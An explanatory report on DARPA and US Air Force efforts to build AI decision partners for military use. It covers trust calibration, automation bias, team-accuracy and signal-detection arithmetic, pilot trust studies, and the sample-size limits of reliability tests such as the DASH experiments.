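# Trustworthy AI partners for military decision-making

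## From decision aid to partner: the idea and its assumptions

A military decision aid is software that helps an officer choose between options. It might rank routes for a supply convoy or compare courses of action, the alternative plans that a staff presents to a commander. The officer asks a question, the software returns an answer, and the officer decides what to do next. Such aids date back to the 1950s.

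Since 2018 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the US military, has sought AI systems that work as partners rather than only as decision aids. An AI partner is meant to share in the decision by recommending, explaining, adapting to the person who works with it (the operator), and in some cases deciding by itself under delegated authority.

There is no sharp line between a decision aid and a partner, and researchers dispute whether "teammate" is a fair word for software. But as a system moves from aid to partner, its output becomes harder to check. An officer can check a convoy distance against a map. It is much harder to check a recommendation that already weighs fuel, weather, threat and the commander's priorities against each other, particularly in a few seconds, so the officer has to decide how far to trust the system. DARPA has put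 much of its hope in systems that can explain their recommendations, but explanations take time to read, and it is not obvious that they improve human judgement when time is short.

### From Licklider to AI Next

The idea is almost sixty years older than DARPA's campaign. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960), who later headed the agency's computing office, proposed a close partnership between people and computers. He wanted people to think with a computer "in the same way that you think with a colleague". Computers at the time could only solve problems that someone had already formulated, and Licklider wanted them to help with the formulation too. He also wanted them to work fast enough to keep up with events. In his example, a commander who wanted a computer's help in a battle would formulate the problem one day, spend the next with a programmer, and the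 following week, after the battle was over, receive 20 feet of printed numbers that only suggested a tactic to try out in simulation.

In this scheme people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results. The computer would do the routine work between decisions, such as finding information, plotting graphs and running simulations, and would make simple evaluations of courses of action. SAGE, the US air-defence computer network, already suggested courses of action at the time. From the start, people were also expected to handle the very improbable situations for which the machine had no routine. Licklider thought this one of the operator's most important functions, because the chance that at least one of many unlikely events will occur is too large to neglect.

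Licklider also described a worse arrangement, in which designers tried to automate everything, fell short, and left people with the jobs that proved infeasible to automate. He did not consider this symbiosis. He did not expect symbiosis to last either, because he thought machines would probably outdo the human brain at most things eventually. He guessed that the partnership would be useful for about 15 years before then, but allowed that it might be 10 or 500.

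DARPA later described the field as three waves, which John Launchbury, then director of its Information Innovation Office, set out in *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017). In the first wave, experts wrote their knowledge down as rules, as in tax software. These systems reason well about the facts they are given, but they cannot learn and are poor at perceiving the world. In the second wave, statistical learning, engineers train a model on many examples until it can tell one face or word from another. Launchbury called such systems "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable". One of his examples was an image classifier that recognised a panda until an engineer added a distortion invisible to people, after which it labelled the image a gibbon with 99% certainty. This unreliability is a problem for an officer who has to act on a single output, because a system's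 good average performance does not show whether that output is wrong.

The hoped-for third-wave systems would build models of how things in the world work, learn from one or two examples instead of 50,000, and give reasons for their answers. When a second-wave system labelled a picture as a cat, its only explanation was that "cat" had the highest probability. Launchbury wanted an explanation that mentioned ears, paws and fur.

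In September 2018 DARPA (2018) announced AI Next, a campaign of more than $2 billion to bring about this third wave. The agency's director, Steven Walker, spoke of turning computers from specialised tools into "partners in problem-solving". The program description, *AI Next Campaign*, envisioned machines that "function more as colleagues than as tools" and named human-machine symbiosis as a goal. DARPA's argument was again about speed: sensors and networks produce data faster than people can absorb it, so people need help with complex decisions that cannot wait.

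In *Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, DARPA's deputy director, Peter Highnam (2019), told a Senate subcommittee that a partner needs enough common sense to know "when to speak and what to say", which requires a good idea of what each person already knows. This matters for explanation because users would soon switch off a system that interrupted them to state the obvious, particularly under stress.

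AI Next is now complete, and the wave scheme only partly fits current systems. In Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War*, the defence analyst Vincent Carchidi places large language models in the second wave, because they learn statistical associations from data, and says the third has yet to arrive fully. That seems right about how the models learn, but Launchbury's criteria for the third wave no longer distinguish it very well from the second. In *Building AI That Humans Can Trust*, Kitware (2026) describes a system it built for DARPA in which language models score the options in a medical emergency, write out reasons for the scores, and adapt to a particular decision-maker from a few examples. The written reasons may not describe what actually produced the scores.

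The goal has outlasted the campaign. In 2026, DARPA and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced AI Forge, a joint research program. NSF says the program aims to develop AI that is more reliable and predictable when the stakes are high, understandable to its operators, and secure against attack.

### The chain of assumptions

For a partner of this kind to improve decisions, six things have to hold, and each leans on the ones before it:

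1. The system is reliable.
2. The operator can learn when it is reliable and when it is not.
3. Explanations help the operator to learn this.
4. The operator's trust then matches the system's actual reliability in the case at hand.
5. Trust of that sort leads the operator to follow correct recommendations and reject wrong ones.
6. When something goes wrong anyway, a person can still catch the error and stop it.

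An invented case shows how much depends on each assumption. A pilot has ejected over wooded hills, and an officer at a rescue desk has three drones in the air. The software recommends sending Drone 2 to search. The officer has 20 seconds to accept or reject the recommendation, because after that Drone 2 will not have enough fuel to turn back.

Reliability is how often the system's output is correct under stated conditions. Suppose that the software picks the best drone 90 times out of 100 in clear weather but only 50 in fog, because its developers trained it mostly on clear-weather flights. Tonight there is fog in the valley, so the first link is weak. The second has failed, because the officer has used the software for a month of fine days, has seen it succeed nine times in ten, and has no reason to expect anything else.

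An explanation is information about why the system produced a particular output or how it generally behaves. The officer's screen shows that Drone 2 is the nearest, has the most fuel and carries a thermal camera. This is true and takes eight seconds to read, but it doesn't help with the fog. A warning that the software often chooses badly in fog would take two seconds to read and might change the decision. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, David Gunning (2017), who managed DARPA's program on explanation, listed the questions that a user would want answered, including "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?". The officer needs answers to the last two, but the screen answers only the first.

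Trust is the operator's attitude that the system will help achieve the goal in an uncertain situation. It is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability in the current case. This officer's trust would be appropriate for a system that is right nine times in ten, but it is far too high tonight, and the three true facts on the screen may well have raised it further.

Reliance is whether the operator follows the system, regardless of how much they trust it. An officer with serious doubts might still press "accept" because 12 seconds are not enough to compare the other two drones. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it enough. The opposite failure, disuse, is rejecting advice that is correct. Two measures cover these failures: the hit rate, which is the share of correct recommendations that the operator accepts, and the correct-rejection rate, which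 is the share of wrong ones that the operator rejects.

An example shows why these have to go together with reliability. Suppose the officer accepts 90% of correct recommendations, rejects half of the wrong ones, and finds the right drone three times in five after rejecting a wrong one. Suppose also that rejecting a correct recommendation always means sending a worse drone. Over 100 clear-weather missions, the officer accepts 81 of the 90 correct recommendations, rejects 5 of the 10 wrong ones and repairs 3 of those, so the right drone flies 84 times. Accepting everything would have given 90. In fog, where only 50 of 100 recommendations are correct, the same habits give 45 plus 15, or 60, against 50 for accepting everything. The same officer's checking therefore worsens the results in clear weather but improves them in fog. Knowing which situation applies would help the officer, but the explanation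 left that out.

Human oversight is a person's authority and practical ability to direct, check, reject or stop what the system does. The officer has the authority, since there is a "reject" button. The practical ability depends on details such as whether a weather report is on the same screen and whether anyone has prepared a second choice. Nobody can recover the lost option after the 20 seconds are up.

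### Advice, veto and delegation

In this example the system gives advice, and nothing happens until a person agrees. If the officer freezes, Drone 2 flies on past the valley. A small change in the software would give the officer a veto instead. Drone 2 would then turn towards the valley after 20 seconds unless someone objected, so freezing would amount to consent. Under delegation, the software would assign drones all night without anyone reviewing each choice.

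All three arrangements exist or are in preparation. SAGE gave advice. A test of modified F-16 fighters comes close to the veto. DARPA (2026) reported in July that an AI agent flies the aircraft while a pilot in the cockpit monitors it and can take back control with a switch, which DARPA calls "human-on-the-loop". The US Army's Project Griffin would use delegation. According to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026), the Army wants agents that take in data from its network sensors and automatically carry out defensive actions against attackers.

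A single system can also mix these. In DARPA's air-combat program, *ACE*, a human may choose the overall strategy, the targets and the weapons, while the machine handles the details of manoeuvre.

The chain of assumptions applies differently depending on whether the system advises or decides. When it only advises, the operator can read an explanation while making the decision, even if hurriedly. When decisions are delegated to the system, the operator has to decide beforehand whether to trust it with a whole class of cases, and explanations can help only with that earlier choice or with an inquiry afterwards. Oversight then means setting limits in advance and noticing when a run of decisions has gone wrong.

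### Five programs

DARPA has spread the assumptions over several programs. These five matter most here.

| Program | Dates | Task | Assumption it tests | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI (XAI) | 2017–2021 | Classifying events in images and other data; controlling simulated autonomous systems | Explanations help users to trust appropriately | Ended |
| Air Combat Evolution (ACE) | Announced 2019 | Dogfights, first simulated and then in real aircraft | Pilots' trust can come to match what the system can do | Successor program now flying; no published end date |
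| Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST) | Announced 2019 | Helping human teams in a simulated environment | A system can infer what its partners know and need | Probably ended about 2024 |
| In the Moment (ITM) | Solicited 2022, teams chosen 2023 | Battlefield triage, then cyber defence | People delegate more readily to a system that shares their priorities | In its second phase in January 2026 |
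| CLARA | Solicited February 2026 | Combining machine learning with logical reasoning, for uses such as planning courses of action | Proofs can make a system both reliable and explainable | Due to start June 2026; plan runs to mid-2028 |

Some of these dates are less certain than others. The best evidence for ASIST's dates is *TomCat*, the project page of one of its teams, which had a grant of four and a half years. According to DARPA, AI algorithms in ACE flew a modified F-16 against a human pilot in 2023, and the flights continued in 2024. The work has since passed to the Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements program, which will use the modified F-16s. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that mock dogfights within visual range had become routine by September 2026, and that the next step was combat beyond visual range. DARPA (2026) set a planned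 start date of 22 June 2026 for CLARA (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering) in an amendment to the solicitation. The work is planned to last 15 months, with an optional nine more, and each project can receive up to $2 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*.

Trust does not mean the same thing in every program. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* aims for users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" their artificial partners, which is close to calibrated trust. ACE set out to measure, calibrate, increase and predict trust, but calibrating trust can conflict with increasing it, because calibration means lowering trust for a pilot who trusts the autopilot too much.

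ITM departs furthest from calibration. Its solicitation, DARPA's *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), treats trust as a human's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm, which makes trust and reliance the same thing. Kitware says the program aims to raise the share of decisions that people delegate from 60% to 85%. But DARPA chose ITM's problems because experts disagree about them and no right answer exists, so nobody can count how many delegated decisions were correct. A rise to 85% would show that people had become more willing to delegate, but not, by itself, that they were right to do so.

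In *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, Grosof (2026), who manages the DARPA program, defines assurance as verifiability with strong explainability. The program requires systems to automatically produce proofs of their outputs that a person can inspect step by step. These systems must also outperform conventionally built ones at making correct decisions, including in unusual cases. The program pays less attention to the people who will read the proofs. According to DARPA's CLARA *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the agency does not expect teams other than the independent evaluators to plan for the ethics review that experiments on people require. Most teams can therefore meet the explainability requirement by showing that an explanation has the right logical form, without testing whether an officer could use it in 20 seconds.

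## How trust is supposed to produce correct reliance, and how both are measured

Through its programs, DARPA tries to shape trust because it expects trust to change what operators do. The idea that calibrated trust leads to correct reliance comes from decades of research on autopilots, alarms and factory controllers. It is plausible, but the few military studies that have measured both trust and reliance provide rather weak evidence for a link between them.

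### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

Much of the military research starts from Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004), which treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. In this model, people's beliefs about a system shape how far they trust it, trust shapes whether they intend to use it, and they act on that intention if circumstances allow. Trust therefore "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". For example, a pilot may trust the autopilot and intend to switch it on, but still fly by hand because switching it on takes too long.

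Some researchers instead define trust as a willingness to depend on someone, much as DARPA's In the Moment program does. Others define it as the act of depending. Lee and See advise against both definitions because they make the effects of trust hard to separate from those of workload or self-confidence.

Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Trust can be calibrated on average and still be wrong each night. The rescue software, for example, is right 90% of the time in clear weather and 50% in fog. An officer who always expects it to be right about 70% of the time might be correct over a year, but would trust it too little on clear nights and too much on foggy ones. Lee and See would say this officer's trust has poor resolution, meaning that large changes in capability produce only small changes in trust. They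 also want trust to be specific, so that it attaches to a particular function of the system (finding the nearest drone, say, but not judging the weather) and changes as conditions change.

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) named the resulting failures misuse (relying on automation too much) and disuse (relying on it too little). Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. As an example of disuse, *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wilson, Long and colleagues) describes Army operators of the Shadow drone who turn down its highly reliable automatic landing and land it by hand, which takes a long checklist and leaves more room for error.

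Parasuraman and Riley blame much disuse on false alarms, which designers tend to underestimate when the danger is rare. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 radar contacts are hostile, and that an alarm detects all 10 but also sounds for 5% of the harmless ones. It will sound about 510 times, and about 500 of those alarms will be false. The operator therefore learns that nearly every alarm is false, even though the system classifies 95% of contacts correctly.

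They also describe automation abuse, in which designers and managers automate whatever they can without considering how people will perform, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain. Licklider had warned of much the same arrangement in 1960. Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse, and adjusting the operator's trust will not fix a badly designed job.

### Counting correct reliance

Analysts can use the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate to work out when a human checker improves on the system alone. Suppose a pilot's radar picks up a series of contacts, each either a missile battery or a decoy. Software labels each contact, and the pilot accepts or rejects the label. Because there are only two options, rejecting a label means choosing the other one, which always corrects a wrong label and always turns a right one into an error.

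Let *p* be the share of labels that are right, *H* the hit rate and *C* the correct-rejection rate. The pilot and the software together are then right in this share of cases:

team accuracy = *pH* + (1 − *p*)*C*

The first term counts right labels that the pilot accepted, and the second counts wrong labels that the pilot caught. Accepting everything would give an accuracy of *p*, so the pilot helps only if the total is higher than *p*, which means *C* must exceed *p*(1 − *H*)/(1 − *p*).

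If the software is right 75% of the time and the pilot accepts 90% of its correct labels, then over 100 contacts the pilot rejects 7.5 correct labels. To improve on the software alone, the pilot has to catch more than 7.5 of the 25 wrong labels, or 30%, which seems achievable.

Now suppose the software is right 97% of the time and a more careful pilot accepts 98% of its right labels. Out of 100 labels, the pilot rejects only about 1.9 right ones, but there are just 3 wrong ones to catch, so *C* has to exceed about 65% for checking to help. If the pilot still accepted only 90% of right labels, checking could not help, because even catching every error would leave the team right about 90% of the time, below the software's 97%. The operator therefore has to check more accurately as the software improves, even though errors become rarer and the operator gets less practice at spotting them.

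The formula counts all errors equally, but a real commander might accept a few more missed batteries to avoid one strike on a hospital. It also assumes that anyone who rejects a wrong answer then picks the right one. The rescue officer, who had three drones to choose from, did so only three times in five. At that rate, the 30% threshold in the first example rises to 50%.

*H* and *C* also combine the operator's ability to tell right advice from wrong with the operator's general readiness to accept advice. A pilot who starts accepting nearly everything will have a higher *H* and a lower *C* without getting any better at telling right advice from wrong. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that each recommendation gives the operator some impression of how likely it is to be right, and that the operator accepts it if that impression is above some cutoff. Right advice gives a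 stronger impression on average, but some wrong advice seems more likely to be right than some right advice does.

Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. With the usual assumption that both sets of impressions follow normal curves of equal width, it is

*d′* = *z*(*H*) + *z*(*C*)

where *z* turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. An operator who cannot tell right from wrong advice has a *d′* of 0. Response bias describes where the cutoff lies, and its usual measure is −½[*z*(*H*) − *z*(*C*)], which is negative for people inclined to accept. At the two break-even points above, *d′* is about 0.8 for the software that is right 75% of the time and about 2.4 for the software that is right 97% of the time.

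The next table shows three pilots who are equally good at telling right labels from wrong ones (*d′* = 1.5) and differ only in their cutoffs.

| Pilot | *H* | *C* | Team accuracy, software right 75% of the time | Team accuracy, software right 97% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias either way | 77% | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| Inclined to accept | 95% | 44% | 82% | 93% |
| Strongly inclined to accept | 99% | 20% | 79% | 97% (just under) |
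| Accepts everything, for comparison | 100% | 0% | 75% | 97% |

All three improve on the weaker software, but none improves on the stronger. Even with the best possible cutoff, a pilot of this sensitivity would raise the stronger software's 97% only to about 97.1%.

Calibrated trust, in the sense of knowing how reliable the software is overall, helps a pilot choose a sensible cutoff but not identify which labels are wrong. That requires information that differs between correct and incorrect labels, such as a second sensor's reading or a warning about fog. Lee and See's concepts of resolution and specificity concern this ability to tell cases apart. An explanation that only makes every recommendation look more convincing would raise *H*, lower *C* and leave *d′* unchanged.

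### How researchers measure trust

Reliance is fairly easy to record, since software can log what the operator accepted. Trust is harder to measure, and researchers have tried at least four methods.

The most common measure of trust is a questionnaire. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a study for the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, used two standard ones. Participants answered six items about their general propensity to trust automation beforehand, and a 12-item checklist about the system after using it. Questionnaires are cheap and comparable between studies, but a score taken after a mission cannot show whether the pilot's trust fell when the system made its first mistake.

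In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) asked people supervising search-and-rescue drones to rate their trust from 1 to 5 repeatedly during the mission. The ratings were related to whether people complied with a recommendation, checked it or rejected it. The drawback of this method is that people must keep rating their trust while doing the job.

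Researchers can track gaze without asking people questions. If a pilot keeps looking back at what the autopilot is doing, that may be a sign of low trust. Long stretches without a look may be a sign of high trust, but they may also mean that the pilot is busy or has missed something.

Ranes and colleagues decided against using physiological sensor data, such as heart rate and skin conductance, to measure trust, because these signals track arousal and so are better suited to measuring stress. A pilot's heart rate can rise for many reasons during a dogfight.

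Researchers want to replace self-reports of trust with measurements of gaze and pulse, but they usually check those measurements against self-reports. If the trust people report has little to do with how they use a system, a sensor that predicts those reports perfectly will also predict use poorly. Some researchers avoid this problem by treating use itself as the measure of trust, but then they cannot test whether trust leads to use.

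### Measuring pilots' trust in dogfights

DARPA's air-combat program, ACE, needed such measures because a pilot who kept watching the AI fly the dogfight would have little attention left for the wider battle. SoarTech, a company that builds autonomous systems and interfaces, led the first phase of the trust research, with the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory among its partners.

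Test pilots flew in the Iowa laboratory's L-29 two-seat jet trainers, where cockpit sensors recorded their physiological responses, according to SpaceWar's *ACE program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The Air Force Test Pilot School also hosted a "Trust Capstone" in simulators in January 2023, and trust-calibration flights in the ACE program's modified F-16 were planned for later that year.

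*Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, a set of slides by SoarTech's Glenn Taylor (2022), defines the overtrust and undertrust that the company was trying to detect. The definition, borrowed from earlier work, compares three probabilities: that the autonomy will succeed, that the pilot would succeed by hand, and the pilot's own estimate of the first. Overtrust occurs when the pilot thinks the autonomy is more likely to succeed than manual control but it is actually less likely. Undertrust is the reverse.

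Taylor's model usefully differs from Lee and See's by counting an overestimate of the autonomy as overtrust only if it changes the decision. Suppose a pilot wins 60% of fights by hand and the autonomy wins 50%. If the pilot believes the autonomy wins 70%, they will wrongly leave it in control, which is overtrust under both models. If they believe it wins 55%, they are also mistaken but will still correctly take over, so only Lee and See's model counts this as overtrust.

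Applying this in flight requires a good estimate of the autonomy's chances in the current fight. SoarTech planned to have a separate assessor make this estimate from past performance in similar situations, and to show the pilot the chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. Taylor reported that the figure was difficult to compute and would have to be reliable to be useful. The published work made more progress on modeling pilots' trust. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human – AI Trust* (2021) described a model of that trust, built from pilots' interactions with the system and their physiological data, and identified comparing it with the autonomy's actual capabilities as the next step.

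Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, had nine pilots fly nine short combat scenarios in a real aircraft. Each pilot did a mission-management task while monitoring an autonomous agent that controlled the aircraft. The researchers inferred trust from how often pilots disengaged the agent, how much they cross-checked it and how heavy their workload was, and validated these indicators against conventional self-reports. They left it to future work to sort the measured trust into appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust. A pilot who never looked up from the mission task could therefore have been trusting the agent appropriately or too much.

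The research then moved from measuring pilots' attention to guiding it. Thompson's (2022) master's thesis, *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, looked for the phases of air combat in which a pilot has attention to spare. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026), partly funded by ACE, tested a system meant to help pilots divide their attention during live combat manoeuvres. With the system on, pilots did better at their other tasks, reported less workload and trusted the autonomy more. The rise in trust is harder to judge than the improvement in performance, because it improves calibration only if trust was too low before, and because the autonomous agents in this experiment only appeared to control the aircraft.

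### Target or decoy in an F-16 simulator

*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025), a study at the simulation company CAE USA, comes closer to testing the whole sequence from accuracy to trust to choice. Scielzo and Lin put 28 people, half of them military pilots, in an F-16 simulator with a tablet for controlling four uncrewed aircraft. In each of four missions to suppress enemy air defences, the participants had to decide whether five radar contacts were real targets or decoys.

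The system gave each contact a confidence score, and a score above 80% amounted to a recommendation to attack. Some scores were misleading. Participants could check a score by opening the readings from the individual aircraft, and after each decision they received a report on whether they had been right. In two missions they also had to steer around hostile boats, which was meant to add workload.

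Trust averaged 3.82 on the 1-to-5 continuous rating in missions where the recommendations were good, or at least started well, and 2.37 in missions where they were bad or started badly. Participants also followed more of the recommendations in the first group of missions. Early accuracy seemed to set the level of trust for the rest of a mission, though the paper describes the third mission inconsistently. Its design table lists the recommendations as wrong throughout, while the analysis treats them as right for the first three contacts. The high trust in that mission fits the analysis better.

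The link from trust to performance is less clear. The continuous rating had no significant correlation with how many recommendations participants followed or how accurately they identified contacts, but the questionnaire after each mission correlated with both, at 0.48 and 0.41. Scielzo and Lin take this as support for the view that higher trust improves performance, but the correlations could easily have another explanation. When the system was accurate, people trusted it more and also identified more contacts correctly, so trust and performance would rise together even if trust had no effect on anyone's choices. Participants had also read the reports on their performance before they filled in the questionnaire.

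The study also can't show whether the recommendations participants rejected were the incorrect ones. Participants may have followed fewer recommendations in the bad missions because they spotted individual errors (sensitivity), or because they saw two failures and began to doubt every recommendation (a change of bias). Separate figures for *H* and *C* would show which explanation is right.

The physiological measurements were less successful. The simulator's metal shell interfered with the wireless wristbands, and only the pilots' heart data were usable. Heart rate differed between the 30 seconds before and the 30 seconds after a report on a decision by 0.02 on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of about 0.28. This very small effect may only reflect the pilots' reaction to receiving news.

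The workload manipulation also had little effect. Participants who found the first mission more demanding performed worse in it, but this pattern did not hold in the other missions. Scielzo and Lin suspect that avoiding boats was too easy.

### When trust scores fail to predict use

The Army study by Ranes and colleagues tested more directly whether trust leads to use, and did not find that it does. Seventeen Army aviators did four five-minute trials on a simulator in which they had to track a target, manage resources, monitor systems and handle communications at once. They could hand any of these tasks to automation at any time, and the system prompted them to do so when their performance dropped. The automation was 70% reliable in half the trials and 90% reliable in the others.

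Using the automation improved performance, with task scores about one point higher for each additional 10% of the time it was on. But neither the aviators' general propensity to trust automation nor their trust in this system predicted how much they used it. Scores on the two questionnaires were correlated, so they probably measured something real, but it did not govern behaviour here.

The type of task predicted use much better. Aviators switched the automation on unprompted in 59 of 68 cases for resource management and 51 of 68 for tracking, which both need constant attention, but in only about 25 of 68 for each of the other two tasks. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when they felt overloaded. Lee and See allowed for a gap between attitude and action, and in this study circumstances explained most of it.

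With only 17 participants, a correlation involving a trait measured once per person would have to reach almost 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. It also recorded how long the automation was on, not whether aviators overrode it when it was wrong, so it provides little evidence about *H* or *C*.

More surprisingly, reliability did not affect how much people used the automation either. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both levels may have seemed good enough to people handling four tasks. Treating the two levels alike could even be correct if automation that is right 70% of the time still does better than a distracted human, but it would be a serious problem for an operator who accepts or rejects advice one item at a time. When there are two options, an operator who accepts 90% of correct advice needs to catch only 23% of the errors of a system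 that is right 70% of the time to match that system's own accuracy, but 90% of the errors of one that is right 90% of the time. An operator who treats the two systems alike will therefore check the less reliable one too little or the more reliable one too much.

Wilson and colleagues had earlier met a similar difficulty with 22 drone operators in an Army simulator. They gave one group a target-finding aid that was 90% accurate and the other an aid that was 70% accurate, to produce two clearly different levels of trust for later experiments. The difference in trust was too small for that purpose and seemed to depend on how tired the operators were. Together with the F-16 results, this suggests that people notice when a system goes from mostly right to mostly wrong but respond much less to differences of 20 percentage points. A commander would often face these smaller differences when choosing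 between systems or when the weather changes.

### Learning from outcomes that come late

Operators can calibrate their trust only if they find out how the system performed. In the F-16 simulator, a report followed every decision. Such feedback is rare in real operations because the effects of an order may take hours to appear and may depend on a dozen other orders.

Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this problem, with funding from the US Office of Naval Research, in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*. Twenty-six video-game players commanded a carrier group in a simulated naval battle. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to send to defend their carrier, and another recommended how many to send against the enemy's. In each of six games, the players had five aircraft to allocate over up to seven minutes, with 30 seconds for each decision,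 and saw the final result at the end.

Scores depended mostly on the timing of the defence. Sending defenders late and a few at a time worked best, but the defence adviser favoured sending them immediately and in groups, so players who had just lost would have done well to overrule that adviser. Instead, players who had attacked early often kept the same defence and delayed their next attack. The timing of the attack mattered much less, so they had in effect overruled the wrong adviser. Players also became more cautious overall after heavy losses, and tended to keep a strategy that had won.

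Parakh and Feigh call this biased error attribution. They inferred it from what players changed and did not analyse the trust ratings they had collected for each adviser, so players may have blamed the defence adviser but not known what to do about it. The "best" strategy was only the one that had scored best in these games. And since no group received immediate feedback, the presence of two advisers or the difficulty of the game, rather than the delay, may have caused the mistake.

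Even so, the result suggests that experience may not calibrate trust. An operator can watch a system for months, take every loss seriously, and still misjudge which part of it to rely on. Parakh and Feigh propose interfaces that show how much each decision contributed to the outcome. In a simulator, designers could work that out by replaying the battle with one decision changed. The officer at the rescue desk cannot replay the search, and if Drone 2 finds nothing, may never learn whether Drone 3 would have found the pilot.

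## Reliability: how it is tested and what the tests leave out

When outcomes are known late or never, operators cannot learn from experience how reliable a system is, so they have to depend on testers' reports. The US Air Force and DARPA have published a fair number of test results since 2022. Some are impressive, but an officer could rarely use them to estimate how likely the next recommendation is to be right.

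### What a reliability figure needs

A statement such as "the software is 97% reliable" is incomplete without a task, a range of conditions, a standard of correctness and a sample size. The sample size is the easiest of these to reason about.

Suppose testers show the software 30 radar contacts and it labels 29 correctly, a score of 96.7%. Software with a true reliability of only 83% would score at least that well in about one in 40 such tests. By the usual 95% standard, the result is compatible with any true reliability from 83% to 99.9%, or from one error in six to one in about 1,200. The pilot should behave in opposite ways at the two ends of that range. By the team-accuracy formula, a pilot who accepts 90% of correct labels improves on the 83% software if they catch about half of its errors, but makes the 99.9% software worse even if they catch them all.

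A system that labels 30 out of 30 cases correctly could still have a true error rate of almost 10%. To show with 95% confidence that a system errs less than once in 100 cases, testers need about 300 trials without an error. For less than once in 1,000, they need about 3,000. Running that many trials is cheap in a simulator but very expensive with fighter aircraft.

These calculations assume that the test cases resemble the ones the system will face in use. If testers try the rescue software (90% right in clear weather, 50% in fog) on 27 clear nights and three foggy ones, they should expect a score of about 86%, and there is a one-in-eight chance that all three foggy trials succeed and nobody notices the problem. On a coast where half the nights are foggy, a squadron should expect the same software to be right about 70% of the time. Running 3,000 trials with the original mix of weather would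 bring the test score closer to 86%, not to 70%.

The hardest part of testing how well an AI plans is probably deciding what counts as a correct plan. If the AI identifies a radar contact as a missile battery, testers can check whether it was one or a decoy, but a plan that nobody carries out has no outcome to check. Someone has to judge the plan instead, so the score depends partly on who judges it.

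### The DASH experiments

Much of the public evidence on AI planning aids comes from a series of US Air Force experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The experiments focus on battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign them to targets and other tasks. In each two-week experiment, teams from industry and the Air Force built software for one step of that work, and the organisers compared the results with those of people working unaided. The figures in the table come from official accounts of the first experiment (Henley, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, 2025), the second (Department of War, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, 2025) and the third (Henley, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*).

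| Experiment | Task | Speed and volume | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Working out which actions are possible, permissible and desirable towards, say, an enemy unit or a friendly aircraft | Decisions seven times faster with AI; three times as many valid solutions | Machine errors on a par with human errors |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choosing the best available weapon system for a target | Recommendations in under ten seconds; 30 times more options than human-only teams | On a par with humans |
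| DASH 3, September 2025 | Generating full courses of action | Under one minute, against about 19 minutes for humans | Best system 97% viable and tactically valid; humans 48% |

In DASH 1, a mixed US and Canadian staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment*. Because the unaided run always came first, practice may explain some of the improvement, although it is very unlikely to explain a sevenfold increase in speed by itself. Having half the staff start with the AI would have separated the effect of practice from that of the AI.

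In the second experiment, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions in an hour to roughly 20 problems, or about 300 solutions per problem. If a tool mishandles some feature of a problem, many of its 300 solutions will share the mistake. The sample is therefore closer to 20 than to 6,000 for predicting how the tool would do on a new problem.

There is slight evidence that errors did cluster in this way. In one case, according to the Department of War, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, so one defect accounted for about two-thirds of the errors. Developers can fix such a defect, although they would then need fresh problems to confirm the improvement. But clustering is a problem for an operator, who might see the tool do well on several problems in a row and then get mostly bad options on the next.

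Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team behind the experiments, gave reporters a more cautious account of DASH 2. The software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while the human staff produced three in about 16 minutes, but he said the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) described the errors as subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, General Claude gave the example of a plan that pairs an infrared-guided weapon with a target without allowing for cloud. He blamed such mistakes on the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks.

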